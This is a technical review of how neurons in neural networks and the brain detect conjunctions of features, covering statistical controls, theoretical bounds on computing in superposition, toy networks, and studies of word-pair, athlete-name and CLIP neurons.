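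If the model uses this interaction to recall that Michael Jordan played basketball, removing it should make the model less likely to answer "basketball". Removing it should not impair tasks that need only one of the names, such as repeating the first name. Researchers can also run the reverse test by adding 0.8 to the neuron's activation on "Michael Duncan". If later layers use a high activation to detect "Michael Jordan", the model should become more likely to answer "basketball".

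Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because many neurons may respond to the same pair of features. Removing the interaction from one of them would then change little, and researchers would have to repeat the test on groups of neurons.

The more common intervention replaces a neuron's whole activation with its average over a dataset. This removes the separate effects of A and B as well as their interaction. In a polysemantic neuron, it also removes the response to unrelated features. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) applied this intervention to GPT-2 neurons that distinguish two senses of a word, such as the financial and river senses of "bank". They compared groups of neurons of equal size and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse.

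| Neurons replaced | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Respond equally to both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the selective neurons mostly affected the corresponding sense. But replacing random neurons changed perplexity on sense A by 0.64, more than the 0.55 change from replacing the neurons selective for that sense, though in the opposite direction. The evidence for a specific effect is therefore much stronger for sense B. Without the random group, the result for sense A would have looked more convincing. An intervention on interactions needs a similar comparison, such as shifting randomly chosen neurons by 0.8 on the same inputs.

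### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have done the opposite, removing a neuron's response to single variables and keeping the rest. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. The researchers eliminated each neuron's selectivity for one aspect of the task and could still decode that aspect from the population.

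We can see how this is possible by modifying the neuron from the second step. "Michael" raises its activation by 0.7 on average, so we can remove its selectivity for the first name by subtracting 0.7 whenever "Michael" is present. The four averages become 0, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The overall average is now 0.2 with or without "Michael", but the contrast is still 0.8. "Michael" now lowers the activation by 0.4 when the surname is Duncan and raises it by 0.4 when the surname is Jordan, so an observer who learns the surname from other neurons can work out the first name from this one.

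Such a decoder has to use the surname to interpret the activation. If every neuron in the population has the same average activation with and without A, so does every weighted sum of them, and no threshold on such a sum can separate the two cases perfectly. A researcher who looks for A one neuron at a time, or with a single linear probe, could wrongly conclude that the population had lost A.

Mixing features in a neuron can help or hurt, depending on what the observer wants to read and how many neurons there are. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes in which each neuron responds to a single value of one feature with codes in which each neuron responds to a combination. With two shapes and two colours, the first code needs four neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour, and two of them are active for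 any object. The second also needs four, one for each combination, but only one is active at a time. The activity patterns for two objects that differ in one feature are the same distance apart in both codes, but the second code uses half the energy, measured as the sum of squared activations. If both codes use the same energy, these patterns are about 1.4 times as far apart in the second code, so noise is less likely to make an observer confuse them. Johnston and colleagues find that mixed codes often make orders of magnitude fewer errors than unmixed codes with the same number of spikes.

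A mixed code for full names needs many neurons, one for every pair of first name and surname. Results are less favourable to mixing when the number of neurons is fixed. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compares simulated populations of the same size and finds that mixed neurons encode the XOR of two cues more accurately than unmixed ones, but carry less information about each cue. In an earlier theoretical analysis, *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2015) found that some common ways of mixing the responses to several objects severely impaired decoding of the individual objects, and that the harm grew with the number of objects. Varying the mixing from neuron to neuron partly reduced the harm. These results are compatible with those of Johnston and colleagues, whose codes give every combination its own neuron and so keep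 the individual features easy to recover.

It is also unclear how common nonlinear mixing is in the brain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear mixing in the two areas it examined. The usual test is a significant interaction in an analysis of variance, which several kinds of response can produce. One familiar kind, according to *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, is that of "Jennifer Aniston" neurons, which respond to one combination of features but to none of them alone. The neuron with averages 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5 would also pass the test.

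### Controls and the errors they catch

*Shuffled labels* help identify apparent interactions that are due to chance, especially in a search over many neurons. With a standard error of 0.1, the largest contrast among 10,000 neurons without any interaction will typically be about 0.4. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole search on shuffled data and compare its largest contrast with the one from the real data. Reassigning all the labels at random also destroys the separate effects of A and B, so it tests whether the neurons respond to the names at all. To test for an interaction, researchers can keep the additive model's predictions and shuffle only its errors. In the third step, they can shuffle a neuron's activations among inputs that have the same two readout values, which removes any information the neuron carries beyond the readouts.

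An untrained network serves as a control for interactions that come from the architecture rather than from learning. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* examined a simulated network with random internal connections. In 30 simulations with 1,000 neurons each, 99.9% of the neurons showed a significant interaction between two task variables. These interactions are real, but a significant interaction in a trained network can't show that training produced it. Hänni and colleagues prove that the conjunctions of many feature pairs can be read from suitable layers with random weights.

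This control is still needed when components are scored by how easily people or models can describe them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled latent, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random versions were often similar. However, latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

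The choice of random network also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues used both the original weights from before training and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the network with new random weights was closer to the trained model. Comparing a trained model only with its initial state could therefore exaggerate what it has learned.

*Correlated features* can produce a contrast in a neuron that responds to neither A nor B. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on texts about basketball and 0 on other texts. If 90% of the texts with "Michael Jordan" are about basketball, compared with 10% of the texts in each of the other three groups, the average activations are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The contrast is 0.8, and making the groups equally large doesn't change it. To catch this error, researchers need texts about basketball and texts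 about other subjects in all four groups.

A correlation between A and B can also be misleading when features vary in strength. A neuron that outputs A² depends on only one feature. But if B is nearly equal to A on most inputs, the product AB is nearly equal to A², so fitting a model with linear effects and a product term will show a false interaction. Including a curved effect for each feature removes this error, provided A and B differ often enough to distinguish a curved effect from an interaction.

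A *word identity* control checks whether a component responds to a meaning or only to particular words. For example, a neuron that is active on "Michael Jordan" may detect the athlete or only the two words. Researchers can test it on texts about the machine learning researcher of the same name, and on phrases that refer to the athlete without naming him, such as "the Bulls' most famous player".

Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 words with several senses and measured how similar MLP activations were for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models they tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, a shared word made activations more similar than a shared meaning did. In LLaMA-2-70B the similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Some of what researchers count as a neuron's response to two unrelated concepts is therefore a response to one word. They assume that the effects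 of word and meaning add, and report an interaction below 0.04 in every model. That limit is small in absolute terms, but an interaction close to it would be almost as large as the difference of 0.041 in LLaMA-2-70B, so additivity is not a safe assumption for that model on this evidence alone.

*The choice of activation scale* determines whether some interactions exist. A neuron with averages 1, 2, 3 and 6 has a contrast of 2. On a logarithmic scale its contrast is zero, because A doubles the activation and B triples it whether or not the other feature is present. Some change of scale that preserves the order of the activations can also remove the interaction from the neuron with averages 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. No such change can remove it from a strict conjunction detector or from XOR. An order-preserving change can remove the contrast only if each feature's effect is always positive, always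 negative or always zero. A conjunction detector doesn't meet this condition, since "Michael" has no effect when the surname is Duncan but a positive effect when it is Jordan.

For a neuron inside a network, the raw activation is usually the right scale, because the next layer takes weighted sums of it. Choosing a scale is harder for the model's behaviour in the fourth step. Suppose the log-odds of the answer "basketball" are −4 with neither name, and each name adds 2. The probability is then 0.02 with neither name, 0.12 with either name alone and 0.50 with both, so the contrast is 0.28 in probability but exactly zero in log-odds.

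## Can many conjunctions share a few neurons?

A strict conjunction detector detects one pair of features, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one detector per pair would need that many neurons. If only a few features are active at a time, a layer can in theory use far fewer neurons by spreading each conjunction over several neurons that also help detect other pairs. Toy networks trained on conjunctions do share neurons, though not always in the way used in the proofs.

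### Four neurons for six pairs

Hänni and colleagues replace the detector for a single pair with a neuron that reads a random subset of the features. Each feature in the subset has weight 1 and the bias is −1, so the neuron is active when at least two of these features are present. The readout for a pair is the average activation of all neurons that read both of its features.

For example, suppose there are four features, and four neurons receive {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. Each neuron computes ReLU(sum − 1), and the readout for the pair (1,2) is the average of the first two neurons' outputs.

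| Active features | {1,2,3} | {1,2,4} | {1,3,4} | {2,3,4} | Readout for (1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If at most two features are active, a threshold of 0.75 correctly identifies the pair (1,2), and the same threshold works for the other five pairs. Each pair activates a different two of the four neurons, but each neuron is active for three pairs, so no single neuron identifies a pair.

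The last row shows why the number of active features matters. Feature 2 is absent, yet the readout for (1,2) is 1, the same as when only features 1 and 2 are active.

The readout for features 1 and 3 is 0.5 because one of the two neurons used for the pair (1,2) also reads feature 3. This share can be much smaller in a larger layer. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 5%, then on average 25 neurons read both members of a pair, and only 5% of those also read a given third feature. The average readout for a pair depends on how many features are active and how many of them belong to the pair.

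| Active features | Neither member active | One member active | Both members active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

With six active features, the three cases are easy to tell apart, but with 20, a pair with one member missing gives almost the same readout as a complete pair does when no other features are active.

The total number of features doesn't appear in this calculation, because absent features contribute nothing, but it does affect the worst cases. With 1,000 features, there are about half a billion ways to choose a pair and a third feature, and for some of them ten or more of the 25 shared neurons will read the third feature by chance. To keep even these errors small, Hänni and colleagues let the number of neurons grow with a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

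The construction also works for larger conjunctions. With a bias of −2, a neuron is active when at least three of its features are present, so averages of such neurons can be used to read out triples.

### The cost of overlapping inputs

So far each feature has had its own input. If the features instead reach the layer in superposition, its neurons have to estimate them from overlapping directions, and even an absent feature can contribute some interference.

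Hänni and colleagues' abstract gives a width of order m^(2/3), up to powers of log m, for m features in superposition. The result assumes that at most s features are active, where s stays fixed as m grows, and requires every readout to be within a chosen error ε of the correct value, 0 or 1.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. In a layer of N neurons, each neuron reads a share of about 1/√N of the features, or m/√N of them. Each estimate has an error of about 1/√N. If the signs of the errors are random, their sum grows with the square root of their number, so it is about

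√(m/√N) · 1/√N = √m / N^(3/4)

This stays small only if N is at least of order m^(2/3).

The theorems in the paper give different widths for different tasks. The last column below ignores logarithms and constants.

| Task | Width | With 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | about m²/2 | 500 billion |
| All pairs, one layer, separate inputs | powers of log m, divided by ε² | – |
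| All pairs, one layer, specially chosen overlapping inputs | √m/ε² | 1,000/ε² |
| Many steps of computation, m features at each step | m^(2/3)·s² | 10,000·s² |

In the last row, the network computes m chosen functions of one or two features at each step, while the two rows above it cover computing all the conjunctions at once. Errors would build up from step to step, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that round each neuron's value to the nearest whole number. The network may still fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

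Real models may correct errors in a similar way. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly changing the activations hardly affected the output, though they call this weak evidence.

None of these widths is a practical estimate. For separate inputs, the proof uses a width of order log⁸ m/ε², and Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. If we take the formula literally and allow an error of 0.1, the layer needs 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as if each pair had its own neuron. The theorem shows that sharing eventually needs fewer neurons, but not how many features it takes to reach that point.

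### How narrow can a layer be?

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) derive a limit by counting. They consider a network design that can compute any list of c conjunctions, in any order, if it has the right parameters. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to tell the lists apart.

For example, 1,000 conjunctions can appear in 1,000! different orders, and specifying one order takes about 8,530 bits. If each weight has 8 bits, a single square weight matrix needs at least 33 rows and 33 columns to store them. In general, the parameters need on the order of c log c bits for c conjunctions, so a network with a fixed number of square matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight needs on the order of √(c log c) neurons. A bound of the same order holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed share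 of the test inputs that is less than half.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with on the order of √c · log c neurons. It is exact when at most two features are active. Hänni and colleagues give every feature its own random set of neurons, and a pair of features uses the neurons that its two sets share. Adler and Shavit instead give each conjunction its own random set, and both features feed into every neuron of that set. A feature that belongs to many conjunctions would feed into too many neurons, so they handle such features separately. Further layers then remove the remaining noise, so the outputs can serve as inputs to another round.

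For repeated computation with c features at each step, this network is narrower than the one by Hänni and colleagues, whose width grows as c^(2/3). But its width grows faster with the number of active features, v. The growth factor is of order v·2^v·log m, compared with v² for the network by Hänni and colleagues. For ten active features, v·2^v is 10,240 and v² is 100.

These bounds apply to computing features, which takes far more neurons than representing them. If few features are active at once, a layer can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with its width, whereas Adler and Shavit's limit for computing them with N neurons is on the order of N²/log N features.

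### Why the narrower construction is possible

The lower bound may seem to rule out what Hänni and colleagues prove. With m = 1,000 features, there are c = 499,500 conjunctions, so √(c log₂ c) is about 3,075, while m^(2/3) is 100 and √m is about 32. Constants and logarithms can't explain the gap, because it grows with the number of features.

The two results differ because they concern different tasks. Hänni and colleagues compute one fixed collection, which contains every pair, so the parameters need no bits to specify which conjunctions to compute or in which order. Adler and Shavit require a single design that can produce any ordered list of conjunctions.

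Their width bound also counts neurons in a network of square matrices, whereas Hänni and colleagues read the conjunctions with a matrix that has one row per pair. With 100 neurons and 499,500 pairs, that matrix has almost 50 million entries. The bound of c log₂ c is about 9.5 million bits, so the matrix is large enough to specify any order by rearranging its rows. This information would be in the readout matrix, which the layer's width doesn't count.

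If every readout is less than 0.5 away from the correct value, a threshold at 0.5 makes it exact. Shi and colleagues therefore reject the idea that Hänni and colleagues save neurons by allowing small errors.

### Conjunctions in random layers

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer's weights and biases don't have to be carefully chosen, as they are for the neurons that read random subsets. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution and the biases are zero, a linear readout can recover every pairwise conjunction to within ε, with high probability. The layer needs on the order of 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of active features must again be small.

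Four neurons with weights of 1 or −1 are enough to see why. Consider

½[ReLU(A + B) + ReLU(−A − B) − ReLU(A − B) − ReLU(B − A)]

If neither feature is present, all four terms are zero. If only A is present, the first and third terms cancel, and if only B is present, the first and fourth cancel. If both are present, only the first term is nonzero, and the result is 1. The expression therefore equals A AND B.

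A random layer contains neurons of all four types. The readout adds the neurons whose weights on A and B have the same sign and subtracts the rest. When at most one of the two features is present, the two groups have the same average activation and cancel. When both are present, the weighted sums in the same-sign group are more spread out, so their average after the ReLU is higher. Other active features add noise, which averaging over N neurons reduces to about 1/√N.

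A conjunction can be readable in an untrained layer, and later layers may have no weights that pick out its direction.

Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why Marks found readable XORs. But XOR probes failed on Marks's model when its weights were shuffled, which the theorem doesn't obviously predict. The theorem's proof constructs the readout from known weights and assumes the input has only a few active features. As Shi and colleagues note, the existence of such a readout doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on a limited number of examples will find it.

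### A dense circuit for every pair

Newgas trained a network to compute the pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Only three inputs were active at a time, so most pairs had neither member active. Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that cases with neither, one and both members active counted equally.

After training, every neuron was connected to every input, with each weight close to one of two values. This differs from the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues, in which each neuron is connected to only a small share of the features. In a typical example, about three quarters of a neuron's weights were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25. For any two inputs A and B, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights for A and B. The table uses a bias of 0.05 and leaves out the third active input.

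| Group | Weights on A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.25, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Adding groups 1 and 4, subtracting groups 2 and 3, and multiplying by 4 gives exactly A AND B. The signs follow the same pattern as in the random layer.

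Only group 1 is active when both inputs are present, but its contrast is zero. The interaction comes entirely from the other three groups. A researcher who looked for conjunction detectors only among the neurons that respond to the pair would therefore miss it.

The network kept this design even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair. Newgas argues that dense weights give a smaller error because each readout can average over more neurons. By this estimate, the variance of the error falls as 1/N for the dense circuit and roughly as 1/√N for the sparse one.

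I am not convinced that this explains the trained network, because the comparison holds only for very large layers. Hänni and colleagues let each neuron read a feature with probability log² m/√N. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this probability is 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so their design would hardly be sparse. Newgas also mentions a simpler reason, that training penalised large weights and so favoured spreading each computation over many neurons.

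Much of the circuit may not need training, since a random first layer allows similar readouts. The two-valued weights reduced the loss by only a constant factor compared with random weights.

With about ten or more inputs active, training began to produce other solutions instead of the circuit, particularly in layers with no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions output roughly 0.4(A + B) for each pair, which is purely additive.

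### The effect of the loss

Newgas's weighting of the errors may matter more than it seems, because the loss can determine whether a network shares its neurons at all. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over toy networks that use 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features separately. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained the first such network. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

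Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features linearly in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the unmixed task. With squared error as the loss, the network served half the features and dropped the rest. When they penalised large errors more heavily, it shared its neurons among all the features. With the fourth power of the error as the loss, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

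These networks show that a low loss is weak evidence of shared computation unless researchers also examine the weights. But they computed functions of single features, so they leave open how the loss affects conjunctions.

### Codes for selected pairs

A network that needs only some of the pairs can learn something closer to a theoretical design. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) divided 16 inputs into eight pairs and trained a network with 16 neurons and one output to output "true" if both inputs in at least one pair were true.

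Some neurons had positive weights to the output, so their activity pushed the output toward "true". On these neurons, the two inputs in each pair had almost identical weights, and the biases were negative. For example, the paired inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons a code. This arrangement matches the construction of Adler and Shavit, in which both features feed into every neuron that belongs to their conjunction.

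The codes overlapped, and neuron 4 belonged to four of them. Inputs 3 and 4 were not a pair, but they shared neurons 0 and 4, so together they produced some false evidence. Neurons with negative output weights helped to cancel this evidence. The two members of a pair tended to have weights of opposite sign on these neurons, so a complete pair had little effect on them. Inputs 3 and 4 both had positive weights on one of these neurons, so it lowered the output when they occurred together.

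The network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, so it could have used a separate neuron for each pair. Adler and colleagues suspect that training rarely finds this solution because there are many more solutions with overlapping codes, but they have not proved it. This is another case in which neurons are polysemantic even though the network has enough of them.

Adler and colleagues also worked out the pairs from the weights alone. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. In networks of several sizes, this almost always recovered all the pairs if the network had seen enough training data to learn the task.

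Their networks did not come close to the theoretical capacity. In another experiment, the conjunctions had four inputs each, and the layers had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors on the training data began to accumulate once there were as many conjunctions as neurons. For 64 neurons, N²/log₂ N is 683, though that formula leaves out an unknown constant and Adler and Shavit derived it for pairs. These experiments show that trained networks share neurons among conjunctions, but give little evidence that they compute many more conjunctions than they have neurons.

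### Recognising names by cancellation

A toy version of the name problem produced a mechanism its designers had not expected. The network received a first name and a surname and had to decide whether together they named one of eight famous athletes. No two of the athletes shared a first name or a surname.

The designers first built a six-neuron solution by hand. Each neuron read the first names and surnames of four athletes and had a bias of −1, and each athlete was assigned to three neurons. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, while "Peyton Ruth" activates two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, and 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

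They then trained a network with six neurons on the same task. A couple of its neurons used the handcrafted mechanism, while others formed pairs that detected mismatched names. For these pairs, each first name has a score and the matching surname has the opposite score. For example, if Michael has a score of 3 and Tim has a score of 4, their surnames have scores of −3 and −4. One neuron in the pair computes ReLU(sum) and the other computes ReLU(−sum), where the sum is the first name's score plus the surname's.

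| Name | Sum of scores | ReLU(sum) | ReLU(−sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Duncan | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Michael Jordan | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons have a contrast of −1 and are inactive for every famous name. The network recognises "Michael Jordan" by the absence of a mismatch, so a search for neurons that are active on his name would find none here.

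Two neurons of this kind can handle any number of athletes, but only because the precision of the weights is not fixed. This is consistent with the counting argument, because the scores need more bits as the list grows. There are 1,000! ways to match 1,000 first names with 1,000 surnames, so the scores must still supply 8,530 bits. Training a network with just two neurons also found this solution, but it took a special choice of initial weights or extra help to escape worse solutions.

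The trick depends on each name belonging to one famous person. If the list also contained Michael Phelps, the surname Phelps would need the same score as Jordan. Adding Barbara Jordan, the American politician, would then make the network accept "Barbara Phelps". The two neurons also give the same output for every famous name, so later layers could not use them to determine which sport Michael Jordan played.

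## Do neurons in trained models act as conjunction detectors?

The toy networks that learned pairs of features used different mechanisms. Some shared neurons among many conjunctions, and one recognised famous names by the absence of a mismatch. Models trained on real text and images could use either mechanism. Several studies have measured how neurons in these models respond to each feature without the other, but there is little evidence on whether the models use the neurons' response to the pair.

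### Word pairs

A language model receives "social security" as two separate tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word does. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that each detect one of 21 such phrases. A neuron for "social security", for example, had to be active on that phrase but inactive when either word appeared in a different pair, such as "social media" or "national security". For each phrase, many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly.

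These results support both joint dependence and interaction. If a neuron is near zero for each word without the other, its contrast is about n(both) + n(neither). The models use GELU, which never falls below −0.17, so a clearly positive response to the phrase guarantees a positive contrast. The interaction may still have started earlier in the network, because the published examples come from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, which receive the output of earlier attention heads.

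The same neurons were far from specific on a wider range of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those examples would not guess that the neuron detects an English phrase.

Several such neurons together can still identify one phrase. Suppose "social security" gives each of three neurons an activation of 2, while "prime factors" gives one of them an activation of 4 and the others 0. The neuron that responds to both phrases is more active on "prime factors", but the three activations add up to 6 for "social security" and 4 for "prime factors". Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other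 word combination in their data.

Word pairs are an easy case for this kind of sharing because only one pair can end at a given position in a text, and the theoretical constructions for shared neurons start to fail when many features are active at once. The weights are also consistent with pair detection. Neurons in early layers tended to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, and a strict conjunction detector needs a negative bias. However, a negative bias also helps a single-feature neuron filter out interference, so the weights alone don't establish that these neurons detect pairs.

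The study did not compare the neurons with separate readouts of the two words, so it doesn't support the claim that they add information. It also leaves open whether later layers use the phrase neurons. Gurnee and colleagues switched off only neurons that respond to a whole context, such as French text.

Three years later, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, extended the search to 1,500 word pairs and newer models. Neurons averaged 98.8% at detecting whether a text contained the pair, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then searched a large sample of web text for the example that activated each chosen neuron most strongly. That example contained the target pair in close to 0% of cases.

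The two studies are compatible, since the neuron in the three-neuron example that also responds to "prime factors" would fail this test too. But the newer result shows that neurons rarely respond most strongly to a word pair, and a high score on a probing dataset can hide this.

Gemma 4 26B A4B did much better than the other models, with the strongest example containing the target pair in 20.1% of cases. This model splits each MLP layer into many small blocks and activates only a few of them for each token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B, so its features may not have to share neurons as much.

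Transcoders are learned replacements for an MLP layer with many more units. In the main comparison, transcoder units passed the same test for 75.6% of pairs. But for Qwen 3 4B, transcoders trained in two different ways passed for 2.6% and 21.7% of pairs, even though they scored equally well as classifiers. A transcoder unit that detects a word pair is therefore weak evidence that the original model has such a unit.

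### Names of athletes

The Google DeepMind study of athletes, also from 2023, tested more directly whether single neurons compute ANDs. The team isolated five MLP layers (2 to 6) that turn the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector into one of three sports. These layers gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

The team's simplest hypothesis failed three tests. Under this hypothesis, each important neuron computes an AND of first name and surname for some group of athletes, and its output supplies all the information the model stores about those athletes.

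If every important neuron takes its input directly from the two names, the five layers should not depend on one another. To test this, the team replaced the signal from one layer to another with its average, but left each layer's direct contribution to later attention heads intact. Performance fell significantly, especially when layer 2 was the source. This rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis, because later layers might rely on layer 2 only to rescale the names by a fixed amount.

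A neuron that detects "Michael Jordan" should matter for every fact about him. One study tested this with nine facts the model knew, such as his sport, his shirt number and the year he entered the NBA, by replacing one neuron at a time with its average over all athletes. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The neurons' effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, both of which were years.

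The third test used the interaction contrast in neurons that directly influence an attention head that extracts the athlete's sport. If a neuron computes the AND itself, the weighted sum it receives is additive and its own GELU creates the whole contrast. In the median case, the GELU created only about 23% of the contrast. The other 77% or so was already in the weighted sum because earlier layers had combined the names.

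The team regards this as strong evidence against the hypothesis, but warns that the measurement involved many subjective choices. The result is also evidence of joint dependence and interaction, because these neurons respond non-additively to the two names, even though they don't do most of the combining themselves.

Under the rival "hash and lookup" hypothesis, early layers first give every full name its own representation, nearly perpendicular to that of any other name, even one that shares a first name or surname. Later neurons then use these representations to look up facts. For example, a neuron could add up the representations of all baseball players and respond to any of them. It couldn't do this reliably from the original sum of first name and surname, for the same reason that additive basketball scores failed.

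In the pure form of this hypothesis, the early layers know nothing about particular athletes. The results were mixed.

| Prediction if early layers only hash | Result |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can't read the sport until the lookup stage | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| Known and unknown names look alike | MLP outputs were larger for known names |
| MLP outputs are no longer a sum of two name effects | Most layers were 60–70% of the way from additive to fully non-additive |

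The first two results count against pure hashing. The second also suggests that the layers respond to particular combinations, since the unknown names use the same first names and surnames as the known ones. This isn't conclusive, because a common first name such as Michael may make up a larger share of the known names than of the unknown ones.

The last row is the study's most direct evidence of interaction, because it amounts to a nonzero interaction contrast for a layer's whole output vector. But the team expected even a layer with random weights to hash fairly well, so a non-additive output doesn't show that training created useful conjunctions.

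The baseball neuron in layer 5 looked like part of the lookup stage. The model clearly used it, since replacing its activation with an average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly served to strengthen a "baseball" signal that was already present. Removing the directions associated with that signal from its input weights lowered the neuron's score as a classifier only from 88.7% to 83%, so it also used other information.

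It is unclear what that other information was. The team removed from each athlete's representation everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' representations. The neuron still scored about 60%, which at first suggested that it used information specific to each name. They later realised that a shared "baseball" signal could survive this procedure if the individual representations were noisy. The classifier scores don't resolve this either, because they compare real athletes with one another, and a neuron that responded only to surnames could do well on that comparison without combining anything.

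The effect on the loss shows that the model uses this neuron, but not that it uses a conjunction, because the replacement removed the neuron's whole response, including any separate effects of the two names. The team also didn't test whether any neuron adds information beyond separate readouts of the names. They describe their attempt to reverse-engineer the five layers as mostly a failure and say that a partial form of hash and lookup fits the evidence but is extremely hard to falsify.

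### Shapes and colours

In vision, a neuron might detect red squares specifically, or it might just respond to red things and to squares. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond preferentially to several shapes, colours or positions. The researchers made 500 images, each with one to five simple objects. For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each feature appeared in them.

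Like any search for top examples, this count can't distinguish a neuron that responds only to pink circles from one that adds its responses to pink and to circles. The study's maps for single-object images are more informative. One neuron that preferred circles, squares, pink and red was strongly active only if the object had at least one of these features. This looks more like a response to any one of these features than to a combination of them.

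The study also calls the outputs of an MLP block's final linear layer "neurons". These outputs are weighted sums of the activations after the nonlinear function, so they can pass on an interaction but can't create one.

CLIP has trouble with combinations of features. One test paired an image of a red square and a green circle with the text "a green square". A map of the image regions that influenced the match highlighted both objects, as one would expect if CLIP scored "green" and "square" separately.

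To connect such errors to shared neurons, the researchers gave every pair of features a superposition score. Pairs with higher scores were somewhat harder to tell apart in CLIP's output, although the researchers describe the correlation as weak. The score adds up the neurons' preferences for each of the two features, so it doesn't measure whether the same neurons respond to both. Ten neurons that respond only to red and ten that respond only to squares give a score of 20, the same as twenty neurons that respond equally to both.

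The study provides evidence that a few components depend jointly on several features. It doesn't establish an interaction or added information, or show that later layers use any combination of those features.

### Gated neurons

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums and so can produce an interaction without a threshold. Whether such a neuron detects a conjunction depends on whether the two sums respond to different features.

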